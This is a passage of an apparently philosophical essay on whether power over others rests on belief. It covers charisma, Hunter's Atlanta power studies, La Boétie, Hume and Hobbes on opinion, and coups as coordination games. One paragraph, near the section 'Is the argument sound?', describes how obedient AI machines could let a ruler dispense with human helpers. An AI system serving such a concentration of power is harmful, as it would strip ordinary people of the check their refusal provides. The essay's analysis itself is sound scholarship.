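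To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose soldiers think there is an even chance that their new commander has a gift for war, and that a gifted commander wins nine battles in ten while an ordinary one wins half. By Bayes' rule, three victories in a row raise their estimate that he is gifted to 85%. A defeat then lowers it to 54%, and a second defeat to 19%. His reputation can therefore survive one defeat fairly well, but not several in a row.

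If the soldiers are right about the odds, victories are evidence of ability, but weak evidence. One ordinary commander in eight will win his first three battles by luck, and his men will be as sure of him as they would be of a genius. The emperor's subjects could reason the same way about harvests, but rain falls equally often under good and bad emperors, so a good harvest was no evidence of how good he was.

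A charismatic leader needs results, but those results depend on his abilities only in some fields. Soldiers will probably notice if their commander can't command. A rainmaker keeps his followers as long as the weather is good, and a prophet who promises paradise after death may never be tested. So the fading of charisma doesn't show that a charismatic leader needs the capabilities his followers credit him with.

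Belief can also help to produce the results when they depend on what the believers do. Soldiers who are sure that their general can't lose may be less inclined to run away, which makes him more likely to win. Their belief then increases his actual capability, and the victories that follow seem to confirm it. That may be why some reputations for invincibility last so long.

### Status without power, and power without status

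People who study organisations use "status" for something close to what charisma gives a leader. Magee and Galinsky (2008), in *Social Hierarchy*, define status as the extent to which others respect or admire someone, and power as asymmetric control over valued resources. These resources can be punishments as well as rewards. Control is asymmetric when one side is more dependent than the other, and the stronger side loses power if the weaker one can get the same thing elsewhere.

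On these definitions, status "exists entirely in the eyes of others", while resources belong to whoever has them. An achievement that nobody notices doesn't raise your status. But even status doesn't quite fit the identity claim, because having status means having other people's respect, which is different from their believing that you have status. If everyone in an office privately admired a colleague but thought the others didn't, they would all be wrong about her status.

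A retired judge whom the whole town admires but who no longer decides anything has status without power in Magee and Galinsky's sense. They would expect her to have some difficulty in a negotiation, where what each side can offer matters more than how respected it is. An official who issues building permits has power even if everybody despises him and he has no status. Applicants keep filling in his forms because they need the permit.

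Power of this sort can also go unnoticed. Magee and Galinsky mention supervisors who depend on their subordinates' technical expertise. A supervisor may not realize how much depends on one technician until she stops work and everything breaks down. But she could have done this at any time, so it is hard to deny that she already had some power over what the supervisor could do.

This kind of power depends on other people's minds in one respect, because a resource gives you power only over people who value it. A manager who can assign staff to a prestigious project has power only over those who want to be on it. But wanting to be on it isn't a belief about her. An employee who hates the project may not care about her authority even though he understands it accurately.

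Sturm and Antonakis think that control over resources is too narrow a definition of power. Charismatic leaders get people to do things without offering a reward, and a police officer can change how people in a bar behave just by walking in wearing a uniform. If power over others is any ability to affect what they do, Sturm and Antonakis are right. Magee and Galinsky accept that respect leads to influence, but they treat influence as a consequence of status and of power. They want to keep it separate from both so that researchers can find out when each one produces it. They think French and Raven's referent power belongs mostly with status.

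Status can turn into control of resources. People entrust things to those they respect, so an employee whose colleagues consider her competent may get a budget to manage. Even if they were mistaken and later change their minds, she can keep spending it until somebody takes it away. Things a respected person already owns may also become more valuable because they are hers.

Psychologists who study power often focus on how powerful people feel. In a common experiment, participants write about a time they had power over another person, and researchers then observe their behavior. Sturm and Antonakis object that this gives nobody any real power. The writing task also reveals what the experiment is about, so participants may just act as they think powerful people are supposed to.

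They recommend using versions of the dictator game instead. The experimenter picks one player at random and lets her divide a sum of money between herself and someone else, usually without either knowing who the other is. Experimenters can give her more power by adding recipients or options. Her decision determines how much money the recipients get, regardless of what they think of her or whether they think of her at all. This is a clear counterexample to the necessity claim, although she needs the experimenter to pay out the money as she directs.

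### Asking people who is powerful

If people can be wrong about who has power, asking them is a risky way to find out. The American sociologist Floyd Hunter used this method in Atlanta and published the results in *Community Power Structure* (1953). According to the encyclopedia article *Community Power Studies*, the controversy that followed lasted a quarter of a century or longer.

The sociologist G. William Domhoff, who is firmly on Hunter's side, explains in *Atlanta* that Hunter began with lists of leaders in business, government, civic life and high society, 175 names in all. A panel of 14 well-informed professionals picked out the top people, and Hunter kept the 40 with the most votes. He managed to interview 27 of them and asked each one to name the city's most important leaders. Only five people from outside the list got four or more nominations, and he added them. He also asked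 34 leaders of the Black community and 14 planners and welfare workers most of the same questions.

Most of these people thought that a small number of men, mainly business owners, top executives and corporate lawyers, ran Atlanta. A majority named the chairman of Coca-Cola as the most important leader. But when Hunter asked who would be the best man to head a new policy committee, 21 of the 27 chose the chairman of Georgia Power & Light. The Coca-Cola chairman was busy with state and national politics and left most local matters to his subordinates and lawyers. So people may agree that a man is powerful without expecting him to do much with his power in a given case.

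Dahl and two other political scientists, Nelson Polsby and Raymond Wolfinger, rejected the method. *Who Rules in Local Communities* (Rice, 1982) reviews their objections. Polsby asked how anyone could know that the judges all meant the same thing by a "top" leader, or that they were right. Wolfinger argued that people often misperceive power, and that Hunter's approach treats a leader as equally powerful on every issue. According to Michael Aiken and Paul Mott's summary of the criticisms, the main one was that the technique "measures opinions about power, not power itself". They also listed the complaint that it confuses power with status.

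Dahl (1958), in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model*, adds that many people like to believe that "they" run things, and that this belief can be stated in a form that is almost impossible to disprove. If the supposed rulers lose a vote, for example, a believer can say that the real rulers are standing behind them. Dahl wanted researchers to examine particular decisions and see who got their way, as he later did in New Haven, Connecticut.

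Victor Jones and Herbert Kaufman made perhaps the best objection, that Hunter never showed Atlanta would have run differently without its elite. By Dahl's measure, power is that difference. A man who commands drivers to keep right, as they already do, has no power over them by this measure, even if they rank him first in a poll.

The critics were right that a reputation for power doesn't prove power, but Hunter's findings on Atlanta held up fairly well. M. Kent Jennings, a political scientist from the critics' camp, restudied the city in work published in 1964. His informants named 23 of Hunter's top 27, which shows only that opinions about power in Atlanta were stable. But Jennings also examined particular issues and found that most people with a reputation for influence had been influential on at least one of them. He concluded that Hunter's method was less reliable than its supporters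 claimed, but also less misleading than its critics said.

Domhoff calls this a complete vindication, while Rice reports that Jennings found pluralism, meaning power spread among competing groups, where Hunter had found an elite. The two verdicts can be reconciled, because informants can be right about which individuals matter and wrong about whether they act together. Hunter himself described several overlapping cliques rather than a single pyramid. Domhoff reports in *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy* that a study of Dallas also reached the same conclusion whether it used reputations, official positions or decisions. The critics replied that southern cities were unusual. They may have been, and a method that works in two cities could fail in a third.

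William Gamson, who studied 54 communities in New England, defended the method differently. He argued that a reputation for power is worth measuring for its own sake because it is "a stable and generalized persuasion resource". Hobbes had said much the same three centuries earlier. Gamson could therefore accept that Hunter had measured opinions, because he thought those opinions were one source of influence. On this view, reputation is a base of power in Dahl's sense, like money and votes. Gamson's argument supports the degree claim but not the identity claim, because people can waste a resource or find that it doesn't work on a particular opponent.

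A reputation for power can also affect others in ways its owner doesn't want. Suppose a city councillor drops a plan for a new park because she assumes the Coca-Cola chairman would block it, and he never hears about the plan. If he would have opposed the park, he has got his way without doing anything. But if he would have liked it, his reputation has prevented something he wanted, and it would be odd to call that an instance of his power in Weber's sense, which is about carrying out one's own will. To get what he wants from people who merely think he is powerful, he also needs them to know what he wants.

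## Why rulers need the opinion of their helpers

A king who wants a tax from a million people can't collect it himself. He needs helpers to work out what each household owes, fetch the money and arrest anyone who refuses. The oldest argument that power depends on belief starts from this fact. Étienne de La Boétie, a French law student who later became a judge, made it around 1550 in an essay that Harry Kurz translated as *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* (1942).

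La Boétie wants to know why whole nations put up with a tyrant who "has no other power than the power they give him". The tyrant has only two eyes and two hands. If he manages to watch everyone and beat anyone, he does it with eyes and hands that his subjects lend him. With some steps that later writers supplied, the argument goes like this:

1. One person cannot physically force a multitude.
2. So a ruler needs helpers, such as soldiers, tax collectors and judges.
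3. The ruler cannot force all the helpers either, because that would take more helpers.
4. So the helpers act on their own opinions.
5. So the ruler's power rests on opinion.

La Boétie draws the hopeful conclusion that a people can bring down its tyrant without fighting him. If they stop supporting him, he will fall like a huge statue whose pedestal has been pulled away. He accepts that a nation that has lost a war may obey because it has to, but he thinks the next generation obeys willingly because it has never known anything else. So a good part of his explanation is habit, which needn't involve any belief about what the ruler can do.

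La Boétie has a different explanation for the helpers. He says a tyrant stays in power through five or six confidants who share in the plunder. Palace guards are mostly for show, and more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by them. Under the confidants are six hundred people who profit in the same way, and under those are six thousand who get provinces to govern or money to manage. The chain continues down to millions. One of the six thousand may never meet the tyrant. He owes his post and his safety from the law to one of the six hundred, so he keeps working mainly because of what he believes about that person.

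Belief in a tyrant's power doesn't always help him, even among the people closest to him. La Boétie says that close favourites killed most of the tyrants of former days, because they feared the tyrants' power and didn't trust their moods enough to feel safe. This is a counterexample to the degree claim, since favourites who thought these rulers weaker would have had less reason to kill them.

### Hume's kinds of opinion

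About two centuries later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the argument its best-known form in *Of the First Principles of Government*. Nothing surprised him more about politics than how easily the few govern the many. He argued that the governed always have more force, so their rulers "have nothing to support them but opinion". This applies to the most military despotisms as well as the freest governments. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his mamluks (Egypt's slave soldiers) or his praetorian guards "like men, by their opinion".

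In that example, the soldiers have the force, not the harmless subjects, so Hume's general statement is true only if the soldiers count among the governed. The example therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the claim that opinion supports all government. Like Weber's rulers with loyal guards and helpless subjects, the sultan needs only the people with the weapons to think well of him.

Hume lists three opinions on which governments rest:

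- Opinion of interest is the belief that government is useful in general, and that this one is as good as any other that could easily replace it.
- Opinion of right to power is the belief that these rulers are entitled to rule. It comes mostly from age, because people grow attached to an old government.
- Opinion of right to property is the belief that people are entitled to what they own.

None of these opinions is a belief that the ruler is capable. Opinion of interest comes closest, because a government must be able to act to be useful to anyone.

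Fear, hope of reward and affection matter too, but Hume calls them secondary because he thinks they can only add to authority a ruler already has. Nobody would have reason to fear a tyrant whose only hold on people was fear, because one man's bodily strength doesn't reach far. People look to their friends for favours, so they wouldn't expect any from a stranger unless he already held office or seemed likely to. A private person's virtue wins affection only in a small circle.

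Hume's argument about fear shows only that fear of the tyrant's own physical strength can't sustain a state, which is less than he wants to show. The tyrant's helpers can also fear each other. Suppose a tyrant has three guards. Each would like to leave but expects the other two to shoot him if he tries. All three obey out of fear, and none has to think that the tyrant has a right to rule or does any good.

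Hume partly allows for this when he says that a tyrant's further power must rest on our own opinion "or on the presumed opinion of others". Suppose a tyrant has three guards, and each presumes that the other two are loyal. All three may be wrong, in which case their mistake keeps the tyrant in power even though none of them is loyal. People planning a coup have to worry about this sort of presumption.

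Hume's argument about reward is also doubtful. A man with a chest of gold could hire his first hundred guards before he had any authority. Hume might answer that the gold is safe only because other people respect the man's right to it, and the right to property is on Hume's list. That is a fair reply about a large fortune in land, but a man and a few friends can defend one chest long enough to hire the guards, who can then defend it.

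### Hobbes on seeming powerful

Almost a century before Hume, Thomas Hobbes tied power more closely to a belief in capability. He wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that "Reputation of power, is Power" because it attracts people who need protection. He defined a man's power as his present means of getting some future apparent good. Friends and servants are such means, so anything that brings them in is also power.

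Suppose two captains in a lawless region have ten fighters each, but the local people wrongly think the first has fifty. Forty men who want protection join him, so he now has fifty. A false belief about the size of a following can become true because people act on it, whereas a toy gun stays a toy however many people it fools. Hobbes compares power to a heavy body, which moves faster the further it goes.

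Reputation can also bring enemies. Hobbes says that riches without generosity expose a man to envy, "as a Prey". He also says that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or by joining with others who feel the same danger. The first captain's reputation may put him in danger if it frightens three neighbours into joining their fighters with the second captain's ten men.

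Hobbes comes very close to the necessity claim when he says that to obey someone is to honour him, because nobody obeys people whom they think unable to help or hurt them. That seems too strong. When a king loses his throne, a few officers may follow him into exile, although he can no longer pay or punish anyone. Some probably expect him to regain power, which Hobbes could accept, but others may simply think that he is still their king. Hume noticed that people will sacrifice both their lives and their money over a question of right, and his second kind of opinion, the opinion of right, explains these officers better than Hobbes does.

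Hobbes hadn't always thought of power this way. *Hobbes and the Question of Power* (Field 2014) compares *Leviathan* with two books Hobbes wrote about ten years earlier, *The Elements of Law* and *De Cive*. In the earlier books, a person's power consists of faculties of body and mind, such as strength and knowledge. Riches, friends and office matter only as products or signs of these faculties. If people defer to a man because they overestimate him, the earlier books treat this as an accident with no place in a science of power.

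In *Leviathan*, power is whatever helps you get what you want, however you came by it, and Hobbes's examples change accordingly. In *The Elements of Law*, noble birth was honourable as a sign that your ancestors had been powerful, while in *Leviathan* it is a sign that you can easily get help. Riches had been a sign of the ability that earned them, but now they are power if you are generous, because generosity wins followers. Science is only a small power, because few people can recognise it in anyone. Field illustrates the change with two people racing for an apple. If power consists of faculties, the faster runner has more of it. In *Leviathan*'s sense, the slower runner could have more if she has friends who will block her rival, or enough money to buy the apple.

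The same idea explains how a sovereign with no special strength can rule. Field says that soldiers, guards, judges and executioners carry out the sovereign's orders because each believes that all the others will. Hobbes later wrote that the power of the mighty has "no foundation but in the opinion and belief of the people".

A ruler can therefore keep the same right to obedience while people obey him less. According to Field, Hobbes uses separate Latin words for the two, *potestas* for authority and *potentia* for effective power. Charles I of England had *potestas* but was losing *potentia*. He tried and failed to impose a prayer book on Scotland, then tried to appease the Scots and Parliament. In Hobbes's view, such concessions make things worse, because they show everyone how strong the ruler's opponents are and so bring them more support. A king who seems weak can lose followers by the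 same process that gained them for the first captain, who seemed strong.

Field goes further and concludes that all power in *Leviathan* is socially constituted, since even someone who can run a four-minute mile needs other people not to get in her way. That may be right about Hobbes, but it doesn't support a belief-based account, because people can stay out of her way without believing anything about her. A fast runner nobody has heard of may get the apple because nobody thought to block her.

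### Acceptance and pretence

Searle's theory of collective acceptance is a modern version of the helpers argument. As Menge summarizes it, the status that people accept carries duties, which give them reasons to act that don't depend on what they want. A soldier who would rather stay in bed gets up because he accepts that he has to. Searle can therefore hold that all genuine power "comes from the bottom up" and still explain how it gets people to act against their wishes. He thinks that even the police and the army are systems of such rights and duties.

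Searle has no good reply to Menge's objection that he never explains why this acceptance lasts. He suggests that institutions are mostly in everybody's interest, but admits that this isn't a convincing answer about power. Counting grudging acceptance as acceptance doesn't help him either, because someone who recognises that he is helpless is responding to a power that already exists, and it is hard to see how his response could create that power.

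The puzzle behind this objection comes from Hobbes. People with conflicting interests will keep cooperating only if somebody can enforce the rules, but nobody can enforce them unless many people are already cooperating. Menge's solution is that people pretend the ruler can already enforce her orders. Once enough of them do, she really can punish disobedience, and from then on each of them has a selfish reason to obey.

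Menge borrows an example from the French philosopher Louis Althusser, in which a police officer shouts "Hey, you!" and a man in the street turns round. People's habit of turning round is part of what gives the officer her authority, though the man thinks he is answering to an authority that was there before he turned. Whether a toaster oven works depends on what is inside it, whatever people say about it, but an officer becomes less powerful if people stop treating her as powerful.

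Officers and soldiers seem to do something similar among themselves. *Thomas Hobbes* (Read 1991) describes a chain of command in which a general orders a colonel and the colonel orders a sergeant, like billiard balls striking one another. Both sides know that the order doesn't literally move the sergeant, since he has to use his own judgement and would need no sense of duty if it did. But they agree to treat the order as the whole cause of what he does.

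Menge also compares power to credit. An officer whose orders people follow doesn't have to "cash in" by calling on other officers, judges and prison staff. Each person who complies also gives onlookers a reason to think that she could call on them. The police are a bit like a bank, which can pay out to any one customer but not to all of them on the same day.

Menge concludes that power can exist only if people misrepresent it, which seems too strong. Suppose a woman shows her identity card because she thinks there is a 95% chance that the courts would back the officer. She isn't pretending that their support is certain, any more than someone who takes an umbrella is pretending that it is certain to rain. Menge says he isn't calling such expectations false or unjustified. His point is that people help to make them true by acting on them. That is a good point, but "pretence" is a misleading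 name for a self-fulfilling expectation.

The account also doesn't explain how power starts, as Menge admits, because it is sensible to act as if a ruler were powerful only if you expect others to do the same. La Boétie's history suggests one way it can start. During a war, the people of Syracuse gave Dionysius command of their army, and he came home and made himself tyrant. The soldiers had first obeyed him because they themselves wanted to win the war, so he already had an army by the time he gave orders to the city.

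### One person's belief and everyone's

Whether someone has power usually doesn't depend on what any particular person believes or does, as Menge points out, even though it depends on what a great many people do. Suppose a town's police can make 100 arrests a day. If one resident refuses to show her identity card, they arrest her, whatever she thinks of their authority. If 100 refuse on the same day, the police can still arrest them all. But if 2,000 refuse, each has only a one in twenty chance of arrest, and more may well refuse the next day.

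So the necessity claim can mean two things. It may mean that the police have no power over you unless you believe they do, which is false, as the first resident discovers. Or it may mean that the police would have little power if hardly anyone acted as though they had it, which is probably true. It is easy to infer the first from the second, as La Boétie does when he writes, "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed." That could be true of a whole people who resolve it together, but a single peasant who resolves it will be beaten.

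This also answers much of La Boétie's puzzle about why a million people would submit to one man. He finds their submission incredible and thinks it must be a vice even lower than cowardice. But each of them faces the tyrant and everyone who still obeys him, which is reasonable to fear. La Boétie says they need only wish for freedom to have it, but to act on that wish safely, each would have to know that enough of the others shared it and would act on it too.

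Power can depend on what people believe even when no one person's belief makes a difference. If ten people are carrying a piano that any nine of them could manage, any one of them can let go, but the piano will fall if they all do. Some people's beliefs also matter more than others'. A tyrant can ignore what one peasant thinks, but not what the commander of his guard thinks, and if he has only five or six confidants, he may not be able to do without any of them.

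### Is the argument sound?

One person can't physically force a multitude, but he can control more people by threat than by force. A robber with six bullets can hold up a bus carrying fifty passengers. They could easily overpower him together, but nobody wants to be among the first to try. He can control them without helpers for the length of a bus ride, but not for years, because he has to sleep. Even on the bus, his control depends on what the passengers believe about the gun.

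Rulers may not always need helpers. Some writers on AI and the concentration of power point out that rulers have always depended on soldiers who could refuse orders and officials who could stall. If machines that reliably obeyed their owner could do the fighting, spying and paperwork, a ruler would need far fewer people, and the opinions of those she no longer needed would matter much less. She would still need people to build, repair and supply the machines, unless machines did that work too. If they did, her subjects' beliefs would affect whether her threats worked, but not whether she could carry them out. So even if the helpers argument is right about every ruler so far, it doesn't show that power over others has to depend on belief.

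A ruler can't physically force a whole army to obey, but threats can keep every soldier obedient at once, as they do with the three guards who are afraid of each other. The ruler still depends on opinion, because the guards obey on the basis of what they believe, but those beliefs are now about what the other guards would do.

The necessity claim holds up fairly well for helpers who act from greed or fear, since they must believe in at least some of the ruler's capabilities. A mercenary has to think that she can pay him, though he needn't think that she could win a war or run a country. A guard who stays because he expects the other guards to punish deserters also believes something about her capability, even if he wouldn't put it that way. A ruler's capability consists largely of what her guards will do on her orders, and he thinks that they will obey her order to punish deserters.

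The idea that power depends on beliefs about the ruler's capabilities explains other helpers less well. The officers who follow their king into exile think he has a right to their service, not that he can do anything for them. A clerk may stamp government forms because that is his job, and never wonder what the government is capable of. Some helpers prefer a ruler they consider weak. La Boétie's five or six confidants manage their tyrant so well that he gets the blame for their crimes as well as his own. If they thought he could see through them, they might look for a ruler who was easier to fool. But it is doubtful that such a ruler has much power, since his helpers are mostly using him.

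Even if all helpers did act on their opinions of the ruler, the ruler's power would consist of their being ready and able to obey, not of those opinions. Imagine an army drilled so thoroughly that its soldiers obey the king without having any opinion of him. He can still use them to collect his taxes and put down a revolt, so he has lost no power. Now imagine that the soldiers all admire him and think him invincible, but are all in bed with a fever. He can't get anyone arrested. Soldiers' opinions of the king usually explain why they are ready to obey him, but don't make them able to.

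## Coups and beliefs about what others will do

A military coup forces a ruler's helpers to decide, often within hours, whether to keep obeying him. An officer may neither admire nor fear the president or the plotters. But he doesn't want to be on the losing side, and the other officers' choices will largely determine who wins, so he has to guess which side they will take.

Suppose he gains 2 if he joins a coup that wins, loses 10 if he joins one that fails, and gets 0 if he stays in his barracks. If *p* is his probability that the coup will win, joining is worth

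2*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 12*p* − 10.

So he joins only if *p* is more than 10/12, or about 83%. Even if he hates the president so much that a successful coup is worth 5 to him instead of 2, *p* must still be more than 67%.

Now suppose there are 100 officers like him, and the coup wins if at least 60 of them join. If each expects all the others to join, each is sure the coup will win, so they all join and it does. If each expects the others to stay in barracks, each expects the coup to fail, so nobody joins and the president survives. Both outcomes are stable, because no officer could do better by changing only his own choice. The president has the same army and the same number of friends in both.

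A public announcement can move the officers from one outcome to the other. Suppose they all expect each other to stay put, and the plotters write to each of them privately to say that the army has turned against the president. An officer might believe the letter and still stay in barracks, since he doesn't know whether anyone else got one. But if a general reads out the same words on the radio, each officer knows that the others are listening too, and that they know he is. If he expects enough of them to join as a result, he joins too. The announcement can work without changing anyone's opinion of the president. It can work even if it is false, because an officer who knows the general is lying may still join if he thinks the others will believe the lie.

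### Common knowledge and the mad king

The radio works better than the letters because it makes the announcement common knowledge. The political scientist Michael Chwe applied this idea to public ceremonies in *Rational Ritual* (2001). *Power and Common Knowledge* (2021), an essay that draws on Chwe, points out that a ruler's supporters have to coordinate, and that monuments and lavish processions help them do it. Each person in the crowd sees the king and sees everyone else looking at him. It would be hard to explain why kings have spent so much on parades if they ruled by force alone.

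The essay imagines a king who is obviously insane, in a country where nobody believes in the divine right of kings any more. People go on obeying him as long as nobody says in public what they all think in private. The first person to say it takes a serious risk, because he can't be sure the others will back him. Of Hume's three kinds of opinion, the opinion of right has gone completely, and the opinion of interest has probably gone too. The king still has power because of what his subjects expect each other to do.

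Even a king can't easily end public deference to divine right by calling it nonsense. His subjects may suspect that he is testing their loyalty, so it is safest to laugh politely and carry on. A subject who said the same thing would be more convincing, because he would have no reason to risk it unless he meant it.

People can coordinate on something that none of them believes, so "common knowledge" is a slightly misleading name for what holds such a system together. In an example the essay quotes from the philosopher David Lewis, I told you a story yesterday about some people who lost each other in the subway and happened to meet again at Charles Street. If we lose each other in the same way today, we might both go to Charles Street even if we both know that I made the story up, because each of us only has to expect the other to go there.

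### Why regimes can look strong until they fall

The mad king's subjects are doing what the economist Timur Kuran called "preference falsification", which is misrepresenting in public what one wants because of social pressure. He used it to explain why revolutions, such as those in eastern Europe in 1989, so often surprise even the people who take part in them.

Suppose ten people all want the government gone. The first will protest alone. The second and third will each protest only if at least two others already are, the fourth needs three others, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first person protests, nobody joins her, and the government looks secure. Then the police beat up the second person's brother, and she becomes angry enough to join just one other protester. She joins the first, which makes two, so the third joins, then the fourth, and soon all ten are in the street.

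A poll answered honestly would have found all ten opposed to the government both before and after the beating. The only change was in how many people had to oppose it openly before the second person would join them. Outsiders could not observe that number, and she may not have known it herself.

The government was strong the day before in one sense, since it could keep nine of its ten opponents at home. They did obey, even though any loyalty they professed was fake. But the government's power depended on a fact about one woman that nobody, including the government, was tracking.

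Kuran's explanation is hard to test on a particular regime, because people have reasons to lie about their views both before and after it falls. Someone who publicly praised the old government for years may find it useful to say afterwards that he had always hated it. Some regimes also look strong because they do have many supporters.

### Singh's evidence from coups

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) is the most thorough attempt to test these ideas on coups. Singh compiled data on 471 coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000, of which 238 succeeded. He also spent 300 hours talking to participants in ten attempts in Ghana, according to a passage of his reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016).

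Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person "has an incentive to do what others are doing", as Good Authority quotes him. He rejects the common views that a coup is a battle won by the side with more military strength, or a kind of election won by the more popular side. In his account, a coup can succeed despite being unpopular or fail despite being popular. The plotters he studied gave very little thought to how the public would react, and he found no evidence that coups are more likely to fail when the public opposes them.

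Singh's officers face a slightly different choice from the one in the first example, because they may not be able to stay out. In *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (Democracy Paradox, 2022), he says that officers dread dragging their country into civil war, and that some told him they had backed the side that was starting to win although they preferred the other. Suppose a colonel gets 2 if his garrison and the neighbouring one both stand by the government, 1 if both join the coup, and 0 if they take opposite sides and fight. If *q* is his probability that the neighbours will join the coup, joining is worth *q* to him and staying loyal is worth 2(1 − *q*). So he joins a coup he dislikes if *q* is more than two-thirds.

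The interviews are valuable, but people who took part in a coup have reason to say they were preventing bloodshed rather than protecting their careers. Singh reports that some plotters convinced him they had acted because an elected leader was becoming less democratic, but he later learned that they had started plotting years earlier. Even after interviewing people for about six hours each, and interviewing others who knew them, he decided he couldn't determine their motives.

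#### Rank

Singh sorts coups by the plotters' rank in the army. Coups from the top usually involve generals, those from the middle involve majors and colonels who command the fighting units, and those from the bottom involve anyone from enlisted men to captains. He found that coups by higher-ranking officers were more likely to succeed, and he thinks this is because they were better able to make a coup look certain to succeed. For example, a general can phone the other generals, and they will assume that he has already phoned everybody else.

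In *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) found that coups by officers who belonged to the political elite succeeded 76.4% of the time, compared with 29% for coups by other officers. Their data cover 477 attempts from 1950 to 2017. They classify officers by political position rather than rank. They count Nasser's 1952 coup in Egypt as one by outsiders, although a general took part. They count his 1954 coup as one by insiders because he sat on the ruling council by then, although he was only a colonel.

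Singh's theory predicts this gap, but so do other theories. Sutton (2016), in a review of *Seizing Power*, suggests that senior officers may simply command more force. Singh's other main statistical evidence is that countries that have had successful coups are more likely to have them again. He thinks this is because officers expect their colleagues to remember the last one. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, doubts that officers would care much about earlier failures if they respected the new leader, since they could blame those failures on incompetence.

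#### Broadcasts

Singh's account implies that coup plotters should seize the main radio station and announce that they have already won and that nearly the whole army is with them, rather than explain why their cause is just. Sutton reports that Singh calls this "making a fact". The announcement is false when the plotters make it, but it may become true within hours. The message also has to be clear. Singh thinks that Hugo Chávez's failed coup in Venezuela had widespread support but that its leaders put out a garbled message.

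One of Singh's cases is the failed coup of August 1991 in the Soviet Union, which the military's leaders supported. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) summarises his account. The plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who opposed them. But Yeltsin's side spread the story that the plotters were decrepit old men whose soldiers were deserting in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their own troops would disobey an order to attack the parliament, so they called off the attack, and the coup soon collapsed.

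Some plotters have also lost after getting on air. In Turkey in 2016, soldiers took over the state broadcaster and announced that they were in charge, but they failed to kill or capture President Erdoğan, who spoke to the nation through an aide's iPhone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties condemned the coup. This fits the general idea of a coordination game quite well, because Erdoğan's appearance showed everyone that the soldiers had not won, but it fits less well with Singh's view that civilians and street protests hardly matter.

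The 1967 coup attempt in Ghana fits Singh's argument less well. The plotters controlled the broadcasts and senior officers hesitated to oppose them, but some loyal middle-ranking officers arrested the plotters anyway. Rabinowitz says loyalty seems to have mattered more than messaging, and that it is odd for Singh to count the case in his favour. What everyone else expects may not matter if a few well-placed people will act on their own convictions.

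Orbach thinks Singh also underrates ideology. When German officers tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944, both they and their opponents assumed that ordinary soldiers would not join a coup while he was alive. The plotters kept telling other officers that the whole army was behind them, but nobody could believe this after the radio announced that Hitler had survived. In Japan in February 1936, junior officers seized much of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers seemed ready to join them. Then the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt and said he would lead the Imperial Guard against the rebels himself if it didn't. Few Japanese officers could imagine the army defying an emperor whom most people considered divine.

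These cases show that expectations can come from what people think others believe. A German officer who didn't admire Hitler could still think that the coup would fail, but only if he thought that a lot of soldiers admired him. Power can survive for a while when nobody holds the underlying belief, as with the mad king, but it is probably much safer when many people do.

### Whose support counts

The game with 100 officers unrealistically counts each one the same. A colonel whose tanks are parked outside the palace matters more than fifty officers in distant provinces. In *When Coups Win*, Capozza (2026) models a person's weight in a coup as coming from arms, command and proximity. People with none of these add no weight, however many there are. An officer in this model still has to predict what others will do, but only a few of the others matter, and they matter because of their capabilities.

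Capozza also interprets success rates differently. Plotters choose when to act, and they wait until the odds justify the risk of hanging. A plotter who stands to gain about as much as he could lose will move once his chances reach 50%, so about half of such attempts will succeed, however strong the governments are. If governments become harder to overthrow, good opportunities will come less often and there will be fewer attempts, but the success rate will stay about the same. On this view, the fact that around half of coups succeed is evidence of the plotters' appetite for risk, but it is very little evidence about the regimes they attack.

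The same reasoning suggests another explanation for why senior officers do better. A general has a lot to lose, so he may wait until his chances are 75%, while a captain whose career has stalled may try at 30%. Generals would then succeed more often even if rank made it no easier to win a coup or to persuade anyone that they had won. This explanation competes with both Singh's and Sutton's, and we can't tell from success rates alone which is right. Capozza says that success is highest among the plotters with the least firepower. If that is correct, it counts against Sutton's suggestion.

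In Capozza's model, the winners purge the losers, so undecided officers have a reason to join early instead of waiting. Suppose the first officer now loses 4 instead of nothing if he stays in barracks during a successful coup. He then joins if 12*p* − 10 is more than −4*p*, so *p* only has to exceed 62.5%. Plotters therefore benefit from a reputation for savagery, but only up to a point. Purges are damaging, and a junta that seems likely to wreck the state has little to offer the people who help it. Past that point, looking more dangerous loses the junta support, which is another exception to the degree claim.

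### Elites without a coup

Some writers extend this account from coups to the ordinary behaviour of elites. An editor, a minister or a party official constantly has to judge which opinions and policies other influential people will support. These writers use "consensus of power" to mean the norms that are common knowledge among a ruling elite, with more powerful people counting for more. Suppose ten ministers all privately think that a policy is foolish. When one of them says so, the other nine criticise him, because each expects trouble from the rest if he doesn't join in. Nobody is giving instructions, though from outside this can look like a conspiracy.

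Such a consensus is hard to attack because it has no leader to remove. It is also slow to change because somebody has to go first. For example, few leading Democrats wanted to openly oppose Joe Biden's 2024 re-election campaign until he performed badly in a televised debate, and then many did so within weeks. Everyone had seen the debate and knew that everyone else had, so it coordinated them as the six o'clock broadcast coordinates the officers. But the debate was also evidence about Biden himself. Some Democrats presumably changed their minds about whether he could win or do the job, as well as about what their colleagues would say, and it is hard to tell how much each change mattered.

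The idea is much less precise than the coup game. Nobody has said exactly how to weight people by their power, and the explanation risks being circular. If a person's power consists largely of others' readiness to defer to her, it can't explain why they defer. This is less of a problem in a coup, where we can at least measure part of each side's power by counting its tanks.

### How far capability shapes these beliefs

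Capability seems almost irrelevant in the coordination game, since the same army can produce either outcome, but that is partly because the officers all know exactly how many of them it takes to win. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) uses a more realistic kind of model, in which each potential participant has his own slightly inaccurate estimate of the regime's strength, meaning the share of potential participants needed to bring it down. Some regimes are so weak that they fall even if nobody joins the coup, and others are so strong that they survive even if everybody does, so beliefs don't affect the outcome in either case.

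Between these extremes, only one outcome is stable if the private estimates are accurate enough. With the first officer's payoffs, the regime falls if a sixth of the officers or fewer could topple it, and survives otherwise.

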